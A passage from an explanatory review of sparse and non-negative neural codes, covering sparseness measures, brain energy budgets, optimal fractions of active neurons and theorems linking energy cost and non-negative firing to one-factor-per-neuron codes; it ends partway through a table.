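# Sparse and non-negative codes as efficient representations: evidence from sensory neuroscience and signal processing

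## What sparse and non-negative codes are, and the claim made for them

A sparse code represents each input with a few active elements out of many. A non-negative code has only zero or positive values. Both ideas owe much to research on how sensory neurons represent sights and sounds. Neuroscientists have argued since the early 1960s that such codes represent the world efficiently. Engineers use sparse codes to compress signals and to recover them from incomplete data, and researchers now look for similar codes in artificial neural networks.

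A neuron communicates with other cells mainly by spikes, brief electrical pulses of nearly constant size, so what it conveys depends on how many it fires and when. The usual summary is the firing rate, the number of spikes divided by the counting time. For example, 8 spikes in half a second is a rate of 16 per second. The rate is zero when the neuron is silent and cannot be negative. It also has a maximum, and the textbook chapter *Principles of perceptual representation* lists both limits among the constraints on how much a neuron can communicate. The code for a picture is the list of firing rates of a set of neurons while an animal looks at that picture. The units of an artificial network give a code in the same sense, except that their values may be negative unless the design prevents this.

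Values in a non-negative code cannot fall below zero, but much sensory information has a sign. For example, a patch of the visual field can get brighter or darker. Two neurons can represent a signed quantity x if one carries x⁺ = max(x, 0) and the other carries x⁻ = max(−x, 0), so that x = x⁺ − x⁻. A change of +3 becomes (3, 0), a change of −3 becomes (0, 3), and no change is (0, 0). The early visual system has pairs like this, with ON cells signalling increases in light and OFF cells signalling decreases. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* (Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues, 2019) describes the input to the visual cortex as separate non-negative ON and OFF channels.

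Splitting takes twice as many cells, but at most one of each pair is active, and neither is when nothing changes. A single neuron could signal changes in both directions by moving from a resting rate of 10 spikes a second to 13 or 7, but it would have to keep firing at 10 when nothing changed. Some cells seem to signal in both directions. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes cells that use both "preferred" and "anti-preferred" features to cover their full range of rates.

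### Local, sparse and dense codes

Suppose each of 100 neurons is either on or off. In a local code, each item has its own neuron, so 100 neurons can represent 100 items. In a dense code, any combination of neurons can represent an item, typically with about half of them on, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. A sparse code lies between the two. If exactly 5 neurons are on for each item, the number of possible patterns is (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), or about 75 million.

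Going from one active neuron to five multiplies the capacity by roughly 750,000. A dense code has far more capacity still, but no animal could use it all, because even forty on/off neurons in a dense code have enough patterns to give every few milliseconds of an eighty-year life its own.

Dense codes cause cross-talk: two items share active neurons, so what the brain learns about one also affects the other. Two random dense patterns over 100 neurons share about 25 active neurons. Two random patterns with 5 active neurons each share 0.25 on average, and about 77% of such pairs share none. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse Coding in the Primate Cortex*, argues that this smaller overlap makes learning easier, since a new association does not affect old ones wherever the patterns do not overlap. Some overlap is still useful because it lets learning about one item carry over to a similar one, and a local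 code has no overlap. The last three rows of this table give Földiák's assessments, and the other rows are calculated.

| | Local | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons on per item, out of 100 | 1 | 5 | about 50 |
| Possible items | 100 | about 75 million | about 10³⁰ |
| Active neurons that two random items share | 0 | 0.25 | 25 |
| Speed of learning | very fast | fast | slow |
| Generalisation | none | good | good |
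| Items present at the same time | unlimited | several | one |

A sparse code can represent only a limited number of items at once without ambiguity. If two items that each activate 5 neurons are present together, up to 10 neurons are active, and those 10 contain 252 different sets of five. Any other item coded by one of these sets will also seem to be present. Földiák calls these "ghost" items.

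He also points out that sparseness by itself has nothing to do with meaning. If the 75 million patterns were assigned at random, the code would still identify every item, but similar items would not get similar patterns, so nothing learned about one would transfer sensibly to another. That each active neuron stands for some meaningful feature of the input is a further, stronger hypothesis.

### Measuring sparseness

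A measure of sparseness has to account for graded firing rates, since neurons are not simply on or off. It also has to specify whether it compares activity across neurons or across stimuli. Population sparseness is the degree to which the response to a single stimulus is concentrated in a few neurons. Lifetime sparseness is the degree to which a single neuron's activity is concentrated in its responses to a few stimuli.

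A common measure comes from Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, who applied it to the responses of one neuron over the n frames of a movie. For n rates r it is

S = (1 − (mean r)² / mean(r²)) / (1 − 1/n)

The fraction (mean r)² / mean(r²) equals 1 when all the rates are the same and falls to 1/n when a single one carries everything. The rest of the formula turns that range round and stretches it to run from 0 to 1. Here it is for one stimulus and four neurons:

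| Rates | (mean r)² | mean(r²) | Fraction | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 16 | 0.25 | 1 |
| (4, 4, 0, 0) | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

All three patterns contain the same amount of firing, and S differs only because the firing is more or less concentrated. A high S therefore doesn't show that a code uses few spikes, which matters for claims about energy. The pattern (80, 0, 0, 0) also scores 1, with ten times as many spikes as each of the three, and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0 with half as many as each. For scale, 5 equally active neurons out of 100 give S = 0.96, while a large set of rates that follows an exponential distribution (many low values, progressively fewer high ones) gives about 0.5.

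The row and column versions can give opposite scores for the same data. If one neuron fires for every stimulus while its three neighbours stay silent, each row scores 1, but the active neuron's column scores 0. If all four neurons fire together for one stimulus and stay silent for the rest, each column scores 1, but the row with the activity scores 0. The two versions also differ in actual recordings, though less sharply. In *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, Reilly, Goodwin and colleagues (2024) played 519 mouse calls to anaesthetised mice and recorded 46 auditory cortex cells. They found a median lifetime (column) sparseness of 0.43 and a median population (row) sparseness of 0.63. They note that the second figure is not a true population value, because the cells came from six animals and the analysis left out cells that did not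 respond.

Older theoretical work often used kurtosis instead, a statistic that is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, doubt that kurtosis suits firing rates, because theorists had studied it on model neurons whose responses could be negative.

### Sparse activity, sparse coding and sparse signals

The word "sparse" does three jobs in this literature, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

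Sparse activity is an experimental observation that few neurons are active at a time, or that each is active rarely. Sparse coding is a model that represents each input as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a learned set, called the dictionary. The weights are chosen to balance accuracy against the number or size of the weights in use. Calling a signal sparse assumes that a few patterns from some dictionary are enough to describe it, and the same signal can be sparse in one dictionary and dense in another. For example, a pure tone is dense as a list of air pressures over time but needs only one entry as a list of frequencies.

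None of these guarantees the others. A neuron with a high threshold stays silent most of the time whatever its inputs mean, so activity can be sparse without anything like the sparse coding model behind it. Beyeler and colleagues warn against inferring sparse coding from sparse activity. They also describe the reverse case. When the model learns from natural images, it produces patterns that look like the receptive fields of cells in the primary visual cortex (the stimulus patterns to which those cells respond), but some recordings suggest that the same cells fire less sparsely than researchers once thought.

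### From economical description to economical firing

The idea grew out of Claude Shannon's information theory, in which redundancy is the share of a channel's capacity that the messages leave unused. Messages are redundant when one part can be predicted from another. Attneave (1954), in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, showed how predictable a simple picture is. He divided a drawing of an ink bottle on a desk into 4,000 cells, each black, white or brown, and had people guess the colour of each cell in turn until they were right. Blind guessing would produce about 4,000 errors, but six people made between 13 and 26.

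Attneave concluded that a major function of perception is to remove some of the redundancy in sensory input and describe that input more economically. He also explained why a local code for whole images, with one neuron for each image, is unworkable. If each of the roughly four million cones in a human retina is either firing or not, the retina has about 10^1,200,000 possible states, far more than any brain has neurons.

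Barlow (1961) connected economical description with nerve impulses in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*. He proposed that the relays along a sensory pathway recode messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information. For simplicity, he then assumed a noiseless pathway with a fixed number of fibres, each of which either carries an impulse or does not in any short interval. A relay can then vary only the average number of impulses. On these assumptions, the best code uses the fewest impulses on average, by giving common inputs outputs with few impulses and rare inputs outputs with many.

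Barlow's smallest example has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. As an illustration, if neither input fires 80% of the time, both fire 12%, A alone 7% and B alone 1%, then copying the inputs straight through takes 0.32 impulses per interval on average. A more economical code uses silence for "neither", X alone for "both", Y alone for "A alone", and X with Y for "B alone". This lowers the average to 0.21, about a third less, and the input is still fully recoverable. Y now fires exactly when A and B differ, so a code chosen only to reduce impulses has produced a neuron that signals a relation between inputs. Barlow also speculated that at the highest level a very few active cells, perhaps only one, might represent everything an animal senses at a given instant. In 1972, his *Single Units and Sensation* included among its five "dogmas" the claim that sensory systems are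 organized to achieve as complete a representation as possible with the fewest active neurons.

David Field linked sparse codes to natural images in papers of 1987 and 1994. As Foldiak and Endres summarise his argument, filters that respond to a small region and a narrow band of spatial detail, as cells in the primary visual cortex do, give especially sparse outputs on natural images. Foldiak and Endres suggest this is because an image may contain millions of pixels, but the objects that caused it, and their positions, are relatively few.

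In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) still held that redundancy was important but thought he had been wrong to emphasize compression. The two human optic nerves contain about 2 million fibres and the primary visual cortex alone has about a billion neurons, so capacity, and with it redundancy, probably increases from the eye to the cortex. Compression would also typically keep many neurons active at once, at nearly equal rates, so no cell would be active for one event alone. An animal that needs to learn how often an event happens would then have no cell whose activity gives a clean count.

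"Efficient" can mean low redundancy or low energy use, and improving one can worsen the other. In the earlier example of 100 neurons with 5 active, the 75 million possible patterns amount to about 26 bits, while a dense code could carry 100 bits with the same neurons. By Shannon's measure, the sparse code leaves about three quarters of the capacity unused. But if each active neuron fires one spike, the sparse code carries more than 5 bits per spike and the dense code carries 2. Barlow's 1961 scheme made the two kinds of efficiency look the same because it treated the average firing rate as a limit on capacity. Beyeler and colleagues use the term only in the information-theoretic sense and explicitly distinguish it from minimising energy. The broader efficient coding hypothesis, that sensory neurons carry as much relevant information as their limited resources allow, covers either sense, depending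 on which resource is scarce.

### The claim in four steps

Put together, the case for sparse and non-negative codes runs as follows.

1. Spikes cost energy, so brains use few of them.
2. Natural sights and sounds have few causes at a time, so a few active neurons can describe them well.
3. A few measurements are enough to recover a sparse signal, so a narrow channel can carry it.
4. Artificial networks face similar pressures, so they should arrive at similar codes.

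Each step needs its own kind of evidence. Measurements of the brain's energy consumption help establish how much energy spikes use, and recordings from animals can show whether neurons fire as rarely as the brain's limited energy supply seems to require. Neither is evidence about the outside world, because a brain could save energy but lose information.

The claim that natural signals have few causes can be tested using the statistics of images and sounds, and models that learn a dictionary from them. A resemblance between the learned patterns and real receptive fields supports the claim but is not decisive, because other objectives can produce it too. *Principles of perceptual representation* cites networks that learned only to predict upcoming images and sounds and developed many of the same receptive fields. To find out whether sparseness benefits the animal, researchers must change how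 sparsely its neurons fire and observe the effect on behaviour, not just record neural activity.

The theorems of compressed sensing guarantee that a signal can be recovered from few measurements, provided the signal and the measurements meet certain conditions. Whether nerve fibres meet those conditions is an empirical question.

The extension to artificial networks seems the least secure. In an ordinary network, a unit whose value is zero takes as much computation as any other, so the argument from energy does not apply. Any similar pressure has to come from elsewhere, such as a penalty during training or having fewer dimensions than features to represent. Only experiments on the networks themselves can show whether that pressure produces similar codes.

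## What spikes cost and how many the brain can afford

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025). Neurons use energy even when they are silent, so the 20% figure doesn't measure the energy used by spikes alone. To separate the two, physiologists build energy budgets, in which they estimate how much energy each process in a neuron uses, add up the estimates, and compare the total with the measured energy use of brain tissue.

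### From ions to a firing rate

Neurons use most of their signalling energy to pump ions. The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts below its surroundings, with little sodium and a lot of potassium. During a spike, channels in the membrane open, sodium flows in and the voltage rises by about 100 millivolts. Potassium then flows out, lowering the voltage again. Pumps in the membrane then reverse the exchange. Each pump cycle uses one molecule of ATP, the fuel of cells, to move three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in. A spike therefore uses about one ATP molecule for every three sodium ions that enter.

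Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, estimated the energy a rodent neuron uses to fire one spike. They assumed that a typical cortical axon, the neuron's output fibre, is 4 cm long including its branches and 0.3 micrometres thick. Raising the voltage across its membrane takes about 236 million sodium ions, and the rest of the cell brings the total to 288 million. They multiplied this by four because sodium and potassium channels are partly open at the same time, so some of the incoming sodium only offsets outgoing potassium. The result is 1.15 billion ions, which take 384 million ATP molecules to pump back out.

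The spike also triggers signals to other neurons. The axon has about 8,000 release sites, and Attwell and Laughlin assumed that a quarter of them release a packet of glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter. Each packet requires about 164,000 ATP molecules, mostly to pump out the ions that the glutamate lets into the receiving cell. The 2,000 packets together require 328 million, bringing the spike's total to about 710 million.

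The budget assumes one supporting glial cell per neuron. When the neuron is silent, the two cells together use about 444 million ATP molecules per second to offset leaks through their membranes. One spike uses as much energy as the two cells use in 1.6 seconds when the neuron is silent.

The limit on firing follows from a subtraction and a division:

affordable mean rate = (energy supply − housekeeping − resting cost) / cost of one spike

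Rat grey matter uses 33 to 50 micromoles of ATP per gram of tissue per minute. Housekeeping, which is work unrelated to signalling, such as making proteins, takes about 10 of these, and resting neurons take about 4. One spike per second in every neuron adds 6.5. The supply is therefore enough for between 3 and 5.5 spikes per neuron per second, the same range that Laughlin and Sejnowski (2003) give in *Communication in Neuronal Networks*.

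Attwell and Laughlin had assumed a rate of 4 per second, based on recordings, and their predicted total of 40 falls in the middle of the measured range. This supports the total well but the individual items much less, since an overestimate of one can offset an underestimate of another.

### The estimate for human cortex

In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) scaled the rodent energy budget up to human neurons, which have longer branches and more synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to each other. He estimated that a human spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, 3.3 times as many as a rat spike.

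The human cortex uses about 34 × 10²⁰ molecules of ATP per minute. Lennie assigned half of this to the ion pumps, because blocking them roughly halves consumption. Resting potentials use about 13 × 10²⁰ of that half, which leaves about 4 × 10²⁰ for spikes. This is enough for each of the cortex's 19 billion neurons to fire 0.16 spikes per second, or about one every six seconds.

Neurons engaged in a task can fire up to 100 times a second for short periods, but the brain's energy supply allows only a few to do so at once. Lennie counted 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds as a strong signal. By that measure, the supply allows 1 neuron in 312 to send a strong signal at any moment, provided all the others are silent. In his summary, he puts the limit at possibly fewer than 1% of cortical neurons.

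More neurons can be active where the energy supply is greater. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about half when a person goes from darkness to rich, flickering images, and Lennie calculated that this would support strong activity in 1 neuron in 63, or 1 in 25 if the cells also fire steadily at rest. The brain as a whole can increase its consumption much less. The 2015 review *The restless brain* reports that changes in brain activity often add less than 5% to baseline energy use. Lennie inferred that the cortex must shift energy between regions as tasks change, and suggested that this is one reason we have selective attention.

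The estimate of 0.16 spikes per second is sensitive to small errors because it comes from a small difference between two large numbers. If maintaining resting potentials took 10% less energy than Lennie assumed, about a third more energy would be available for spikes. When he set several uncertain quantities at once to values that reduce the energy each spike uses, the sustainable rate rose to 0.94 per second, about six times higher but still far below the rate of a highly active neuron.

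### Cheaper axons and expensive synapses

The factor of four for overlapping currents came from the squid giant axon. Later experiments found much less overlap in mammals. In pyramidal cells, the most common excitatory neurons in the cortex, sodium entry is only 1.24 times the theoretical minimum. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) recalculated the rodent budget with this value in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*.

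| Share of signalling energy in rodent cortex | Attwell and Laughlin | Howarth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Action potentials (the spikes themselves) | 47% | 21% |
| Receptors on the receiving neurons | 34% | 50% |
| Resting potentials | 13% | 20% |
| Transmitter release and recycling | 6% | 9% |
| Total, in micromoles of ATP per gram per minute | 30 | 20.4 |

The correction changes the limit on firing less than the table might suggest, because a spike's effects at synapses still use energy. Applying the same factor to Lennie's figures reduces the energy used per human spike by about a quarter and raises the firing rate the brain can sustain from 0.16 to about 0.22 spikes per second.

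Early estimates of synaptic energy use may also have been too low. A 2014 review, *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, argues that they assumed too small a chance of transmitter release. If half of the release sites in the rodent budget released a packet, rather than a quarter, a spike would use about 775 million ATP, more than the original estimate, even with the lower figure for the axon. The total is therefore still uncertain, though both corrections shift the largest share of energy use to the synapses.

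*Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* (2022) describes simulated networks that used energy for both spikes and synaptic transmission. Training the networks to minimise the input reaching each unit saved more total energy than penalising the units' output, even when the experimenters varied the energy assigned to spikes from zero to ten times their estimate. A brain under pressure to save energy could likewise reduce synaptic transmission as well as spiking, which weakens the link between saving energy and firing less.

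More recent energy budgets for the human brain allow more firing than Lennie's did. *Evaluating the gray and white matter energy budgets of human brain* (Yu, Herman and colleagues, 2018) compared a calculated budget with magnetic resonance measurements and arrived at an average of about 1.2 spikes per second per neuron in the awake cortex, roughly a quarter of the rat figure. At that average, about 1 neuron in 42 could fire at 50 spikes per second. *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) roughly estimated an average of 1 spike per second from a brain power of 10 watts.

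Most of the gap between these figures and Lennie's probably comes from the share of energy assigned to spikes. He gave them 13%, while *The restless brain* reports estimates of 60–80% for signalling set off by spikes, with a warning to treat them cautiously. If 70% of Lennie's total supply went to spikes, it would support a rate of about 0.9 spikes per second.

It is also unclear how much more energy a human spike uses than a rat's. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. This suggests that human neurons have about the same energy supply as rat neurons. They would have to fire less if each spike uses 3.3 times as much energy, but not if the cells are more alike than Lennie assumed.

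An average can also hide large differences within the cortex. Yu, Akif and colleagues (2022), in *A 3D atlas of functional human brain energetic connectome*, combined maps of cell and synapse density to estimate energy use in each region. Still, all of these estimates put the average human cortical neuron at around one spike per second or fewer, so strong activity in a large fraction of neurons at once would require more energy than the brain can supply.

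### Why the sparsest code is not the cheapest

A code with very few active neurons saves energy on spikes, but it needs many neurons in total, and the silent ones use energy too. Attwell and Laughlin illustrated this trade-off with three ways to represent 100 different conditions. One uses 100 neurons with one active, another uses 15 with two active (105 combinations), and the third uses 10 with three active (120 combinations). The table gives the energy each code uses, in units of the energy used by one resting neuron. The column headings give the extra energy used by an active neuron and the corresponding firing rate in their energy budget.

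| Code | Extra cost 1 (0.62 spikes/s) | Extra cost 6.4 (4 spikes/s) | Extra cost 64 (40 spikes/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 active of 100 | 101 | 106 | 164 |
| 2 active of 15 | 17 | 28 | 143 |
| 3 active of 10 | 13 | 29 | 202 |

When active neurons fire 4 times per second, the local code with one neuron per condition uses almost four times as much energy as the code with two active neurons. The local code uses the least energy only if active neurons fire more than about 60 times per second.

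Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, had already shown that the code with the largest capacity is generally not the best one once the energy used by inactive neurons is included. In his 1961 scheme, Barlow had counted impulses and assumed that silence used no energy.

For on/off neurons, suppose that a silent neuron costs 1 unit of energy and an active one costs r units, and that each neuron is active with probability p, independently of the others. The information per neuron is at most

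H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits,

and the average cost per neuron is

C(p) = (1 − p) + rp = 1 + (r − 1)p.

The ratio H/C is greatest where its derivative is zero, which requires

(1 + (r − 1)p) · log₂((1 − p)/p) = (r − 1) · H(p).

After multiplying out, the term −(r − 1)p log₂ p appears on both sides and cancels. What remains simplifies to log₂ p = r log₂(1 − p), or

p = (1 − p)^r.

Observing an active neuron gives −log₂ p bits, and observing a silent one gives −log₂(1 − p) bits. An active neuron uses r times as much energy as a silent one, and at the optimum it also gives r times as much information.

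If an active neuron uses no more energy than a silent one, r = 1 and p = 1 − p, so half the neurons should be active. For r = 10 the solution is p ≈ 0.165, since 0.835¹⁰ ≈ 0.165. For r = 100 it is p ≈ 0.033. The last column of this table shows what a dense code with half its neurons active would achieve.

| r | Best p | Bits per neuron | Energy per neuron | Bits per unit of energy | Bits per unit at p = 0.5 |
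|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.65 | 2.5 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.21 | 4.3 | 0.049 | 0.020 |

Even when an active neuron uses a hundred times as much energy as a silent one, the best code is only about two and a half times as efficient as the dense one. A code can also be too sparse. With r = 100 and only 1 neuron in 1,000 active, a neuron carries about 0.011 bits and uses 1.1 units of energy. That is 0.010 bits per unit, a fifth of the best value and half that of the dense code. Almost all the energy goes to maintaining silent neurons, and silence carries very little information when it is so common.

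If silent neurons used no energy, a sparser code would always be more efficient, because the information per active neuron keeps rising as activity becomes rarer. The energy neurons use even when silent therefore sets the optimal level of sparseness, and it differs between cell types. Howarth and colleagues estimate that granule cells in the cerebellum, which are tiny and very numerous, use 71% of their signalling energy to maintain their resting potential. By this argument, a cell that uses more energy at rest favours a denser code than one that uses less at rest but the same amount per spike.

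### What the optimum is for real neurons

The value of r depends on how fast an "active" neuron fires. At 4 spikes per second, Attwell and Laughlin's energy estimates give r = 7.4 and an optimum of about 20%. Their own version, which counts patterns for between 100 and 10,000 conditions, gives about 15%. Howarth and colleagues estimated less energy per spike, which lowers r to about 5 and raises the optimum to about 25%. Lennie used a rate of 50 spikes per second, at which an active neuron uses more than 100 times as much energy as a resting one, and got about 3%. Laughlin and Sejnowski summarised the early estimates as 1–16% and warned that such predictions are hard to compare with data.

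Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks*, calculated a much higher optimum, with 30–40% of neurons active. They estimated the extra energy used by activity at 1.3 to 2.1 times the fixed energy use, which corresponds to r between 2.3 and 3.1. I would not put much weight on this result. They assumed ten glial cells per neuron, which inflates the fixed energy use; Lennie counted about one, as did Attwell and Laughlin. They also used a population average of 3 to 4 spikes per second as the rate of an active neuron, but if only a third of the neurons are active, those neurons must fire about three times as fast as the average.

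By Lennie's figures, the optimal fraction of active neurons is about 3%, but the brain's energy supply allows only about 0.3% across the whole cortex. He suggested that 3% of neurons might be active in busy regions, with only about a tenth of the cortex busy at any time.

Levy and Baxter's criterion treats the number of neurons as adjustable. With r = 100, a cortex that had less than a third as many neurons and kept 3.3% of them active would use the same energy as one with 1 in 312 active, and could carry about twice as much information. Either the human cortex is far from this optimum, or Lennie's supply figure is too low, or the extra neurons serve a purpose the formula leaves out, such as storing rarely needed memories. The newer estimate of 1.2 spikes per second removes most of the discrepancy, since it allows about 2.4% of neurons to fire at 50 spikes per second.

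### One budget fits many codes

Suppose that 1,000 neurons have enough energy for an average of one spike per second each. Twenty of them could fire 50 spikes per second while the rest stay silent, or all 1,000 could fire once per second. The total number of spikes is the same, but the sparseness measure S introduced earlier is 0.98 in the first case and 0 in the second. The average also doesn't depend on whether the same twenty neurons fire for every stimulus or a different twenty fire each time.

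The percentage of neurons that are silent depends on the time window. Zhou and colleagues describe the brain's spiking as about 99.9% sparse, based on 1 spike per second per neuron and a 1-millisecond window. If the same spikes come at random, about 18% of neurons fire at least once in 200 milliseconds. Zhou and colleagues also say that sparse activity suggests sparse coding, the inference that Beyeler and colleagues warn against. An energy budget cannot support that inference, because randomly assigned patterns would use just as much energy as meaningful ones.

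The number of spikes doesn't determine how much information they carry. Sengupta, Laughlin and Niven (2013), in *Balanced Excitatory and Inhibitory Synaptic Currents Promote Efficient Coding and Metabolic Efficiency*, simulated a small patch of neuron under different mixtures of excitation and inhibition. When the input was strong and fluctuated widely, excitation alone produced about 50 spikes per second. Adding enough inhibition to balance the currents cut this to about 25, but the information per second was similar because the remaining spikes were more precisely timed.

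The best code also depends on noise. Wang, Wei and colleagues, in *Efficient Neural Codes under Metabolic Constraints* (2016), derived the best relation between a stimulus and a neuron's average response under a fixed energy budget. Even for a single neuron, this relation depends not only on the budget but also on the type of noise, the neuron's maximum response and how often each stimulus occurs. With plenty of energy and one simple kind of noise, the best code uses all the neuron's response levels equally often. As energy becomes scarce, low responses become more common.

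The limited energy supply may also be a result of low firing rates rather than their cause. Blood vessels and the cells' energy-producing machinery may have evolved to supply the energy neurons already used. To find out whether scarcity changes how neurons represent the world, researchers have to alter an animal's energy supply, for example by restricting its food, and measure its neurons' responses.

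## What minimising energy implies when activity cannot be negative

An energy budget limits how much neurons can fire on average, and firing rates cannot fall below zero. Neither constraint alone determines what each neuron represents, but in some mathematical models the two together do. In those models, the code that uses the least energy has each neuron represent one property of the world.

These models describe the world by factors, which are quantities that can vary separately, such as the positions of an animal and a nearby object. A neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to a combination of factors.

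### Rotating a code

Suppose two units, whose activity can be negative, represent two factors, e₁ and e₂. In one code, the units' activities are e₁ and e₂. In another, they are 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ and 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂. If each unit's activity is plotted on its own axis, the second code is the first rotated by about 37 degrees.

Rotating a code leaves the sum of squared activities unchanged. Later neurons can also recover both factors from either code by taking weighted sums, with weights of the same total size. These two codes, and the infinitely many other rotations, are therefore equally good if only accuracy and squared activity matter. Theorists call this rotational symmetry. If it held in the brain, the tuning of a single neuron would be arbitrary, and recording from single neurons would reveal little about what the population does.

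The symmetry breaks when activity cannot be negative. Let the two factors, e₁ and e₂, be independent and uniform between −1 and 1. A neuron that carries e₁ needs a baseline of 1 to keep its rate, e₁ + 1, from going negative. A neuron that carries 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ needs a baseline of 1.4, because e₁ is sometimes near −1 while e₂ is near 1. The average squared rate is the variance plus the square of the baseline.

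| Signal | Variance | Baseline | Average squared rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 0.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ | 0.33 | 1.4 | 2.29 |

The second neuron of the rotated pair also needs a baseline of 1.4. The rotated pair's energy is therefore 4.59, which is 72% more than the 2.67 the unmixed pair uses to carry the same information.

*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) points out that energy costs also remove a network's freedom to scale all its activity up or down and compensate in the weights that read it out.

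### The theorem

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved the general version for any number of factors and neurons. The code is linear, z = Me + b, where M holds the weight of each factor in each neuron and b holds the baselines. The factors are independent, with mean zero, variance σ² and a range from −a to a. Neuron j then needs a baseline of a times the sum of its absolute weights. If the total variance over all neurons has a fixed value C, the average energy is

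E‖z‖² = (1 + a²/σ²) C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ| |Mⱼₗ|

The first term is the same for every code, and the second is zero only if no neuron gives weight to two factors. In the example above, the second term is 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, the difference between 2.29 and 1.33.

A code could satisfy this theorem by representing one factor and ignoring the others. A second theorem rules this out. The network receives only mixtures of the factors, x = De, and must reconstruct x exactly from a weighted sum of its activity. The readout weights have a fixed sum of squares, since otherwise the network could always use less energy by shrinking its activity and enlarging the weights. If the patterns that the factors produce in the input are orthogonal and equally strong, every linear code that minimises energy represents all the factors, and each neuron represents at most one, though several neurons may represent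 the same factor.

The theorem concerns what each neuron represents and does not require neurons to fire rarely. For example, a neuron with the rate e₁ + 1 is active almost all the time and has a lifetime sparseness S of only 0.25.

### An error and its correction

The second theorem, as published in 2023, did not require the code to be linear. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the proof, and Whittington and colleagues have since added the requirement and a counterexample that shows why the theorem fails without it.

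In the counterexample, four ON and OFF neurons carry u⁺, u⁻, v⁺ and v⁻, where u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2 are mixtures of the two factors. Every neuron responds to both factors, but none needs a baseline. The average energy is 0.67. With readout weights of the same total size, the best linear code uses 1.33, and no non-negative code of any kind uses less than 0.67.

An ON–OFF code does not have to mix the factors. Four neurons that carry e₁⁺, e₁⁻, e₂⁺ and e₂⁻ also have an energy of 0.67, because the squares of x⁺ and x⁻ sum to x², and rotation does not change the total of the squares. In this example, ON–OFF pairs restore the rotational symmetry that non-negativity broke. This is a serious gap in the theorem as an account of brains, where firing thresholds make neurons nonlinear and ON–OFF pairs are common.

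The trick requires more neurons than factors. If the numbers are equal and a linear readout recovers every factor, the code must be linear. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, studied this case for networks that learn to classify their inputs. They assumed non-negative factors whose values are usually small, and proved that each neuron in the lowest-energy non-negative code carries exactly one factor. They also proved that when a network has fewer neurons than the factors its task depends on, the best code is generally nonlinear, so the one-factor-per-neuron result no longer applies.

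### Tests in trained networks

Whittington and colleagues trained networks under three constraints: non-negative activity, a penalty on squared activity and a penalty on squared weights. In one task, the inputs were mixtures of six independent, uniformly distributed factors, and the network had to produce six other mixtures of them. With all three constraints, its 188 hidden units divided into separate groups, one for each factor. When the researchers removed any one of the constraints, units responded to mixtures of factors.

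Autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, also separated the factors when trained to reproduce 50 numbers through a layer of 10 units. So did networks with five nonlinear hidden layers. When the experimenters cubed the inputs, so that the network had to undo a nonlinear distortion, only the later layers separated the factors. The theorem does not cover nonlinear networks, so the evidence for them is experimental.

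*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) reports a comparison that is directly relevant to rotation. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks, some with units whose activity is always positive (softplus) and others with units that range from −1 to 1 (tanh). They examined two tasks that have no computation in common. One requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other requires judging which of two stimuli is stronger.

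Saha and colleagues then silenced parts of each network and scored how selectively this damaged one task and spared the other. When they silenced single units, the score was 0.59 in the softplus networks and 0.00 in the tanh networks. When they rotated the tanh activity and silenced directions in it, the score rose to 0.37. The tanh networks had therefore partly separated the two tasks, but along directions that did not line up with their units. This is what we would expect from rotational symmetry, but tanh units, unlike softplus units, also level off at high activity, so the sign of the activity may not be the only cause.

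### What a sparsity penalty does instead

Whittington and colleagues tested whether sparseness separates the factors, a plausible explanation because non-negative units are often silent. They replaced their constraints with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute activities. The penalty did not separate the six uniform factors at any of the strengths they tried.

For two signed units that carry e₁ and e₂, both uniform between −1 and 1, the average L1 penalty is 1. For units that carry the mixtures u and v, it is 0.94, so mixing slightly lowers the penalty. If each factor is instead zero 90% of the time and otherwise −1 or 1 with equal chance, mixing raises the penalty. The last two columns of the table give the squared energy of non-negative linear codes for the same factors, including baselines.

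| Factors | L1 cost, separate | L1 cost, mixed | Non-negative energy, separate | Non-negative energy, mixed |
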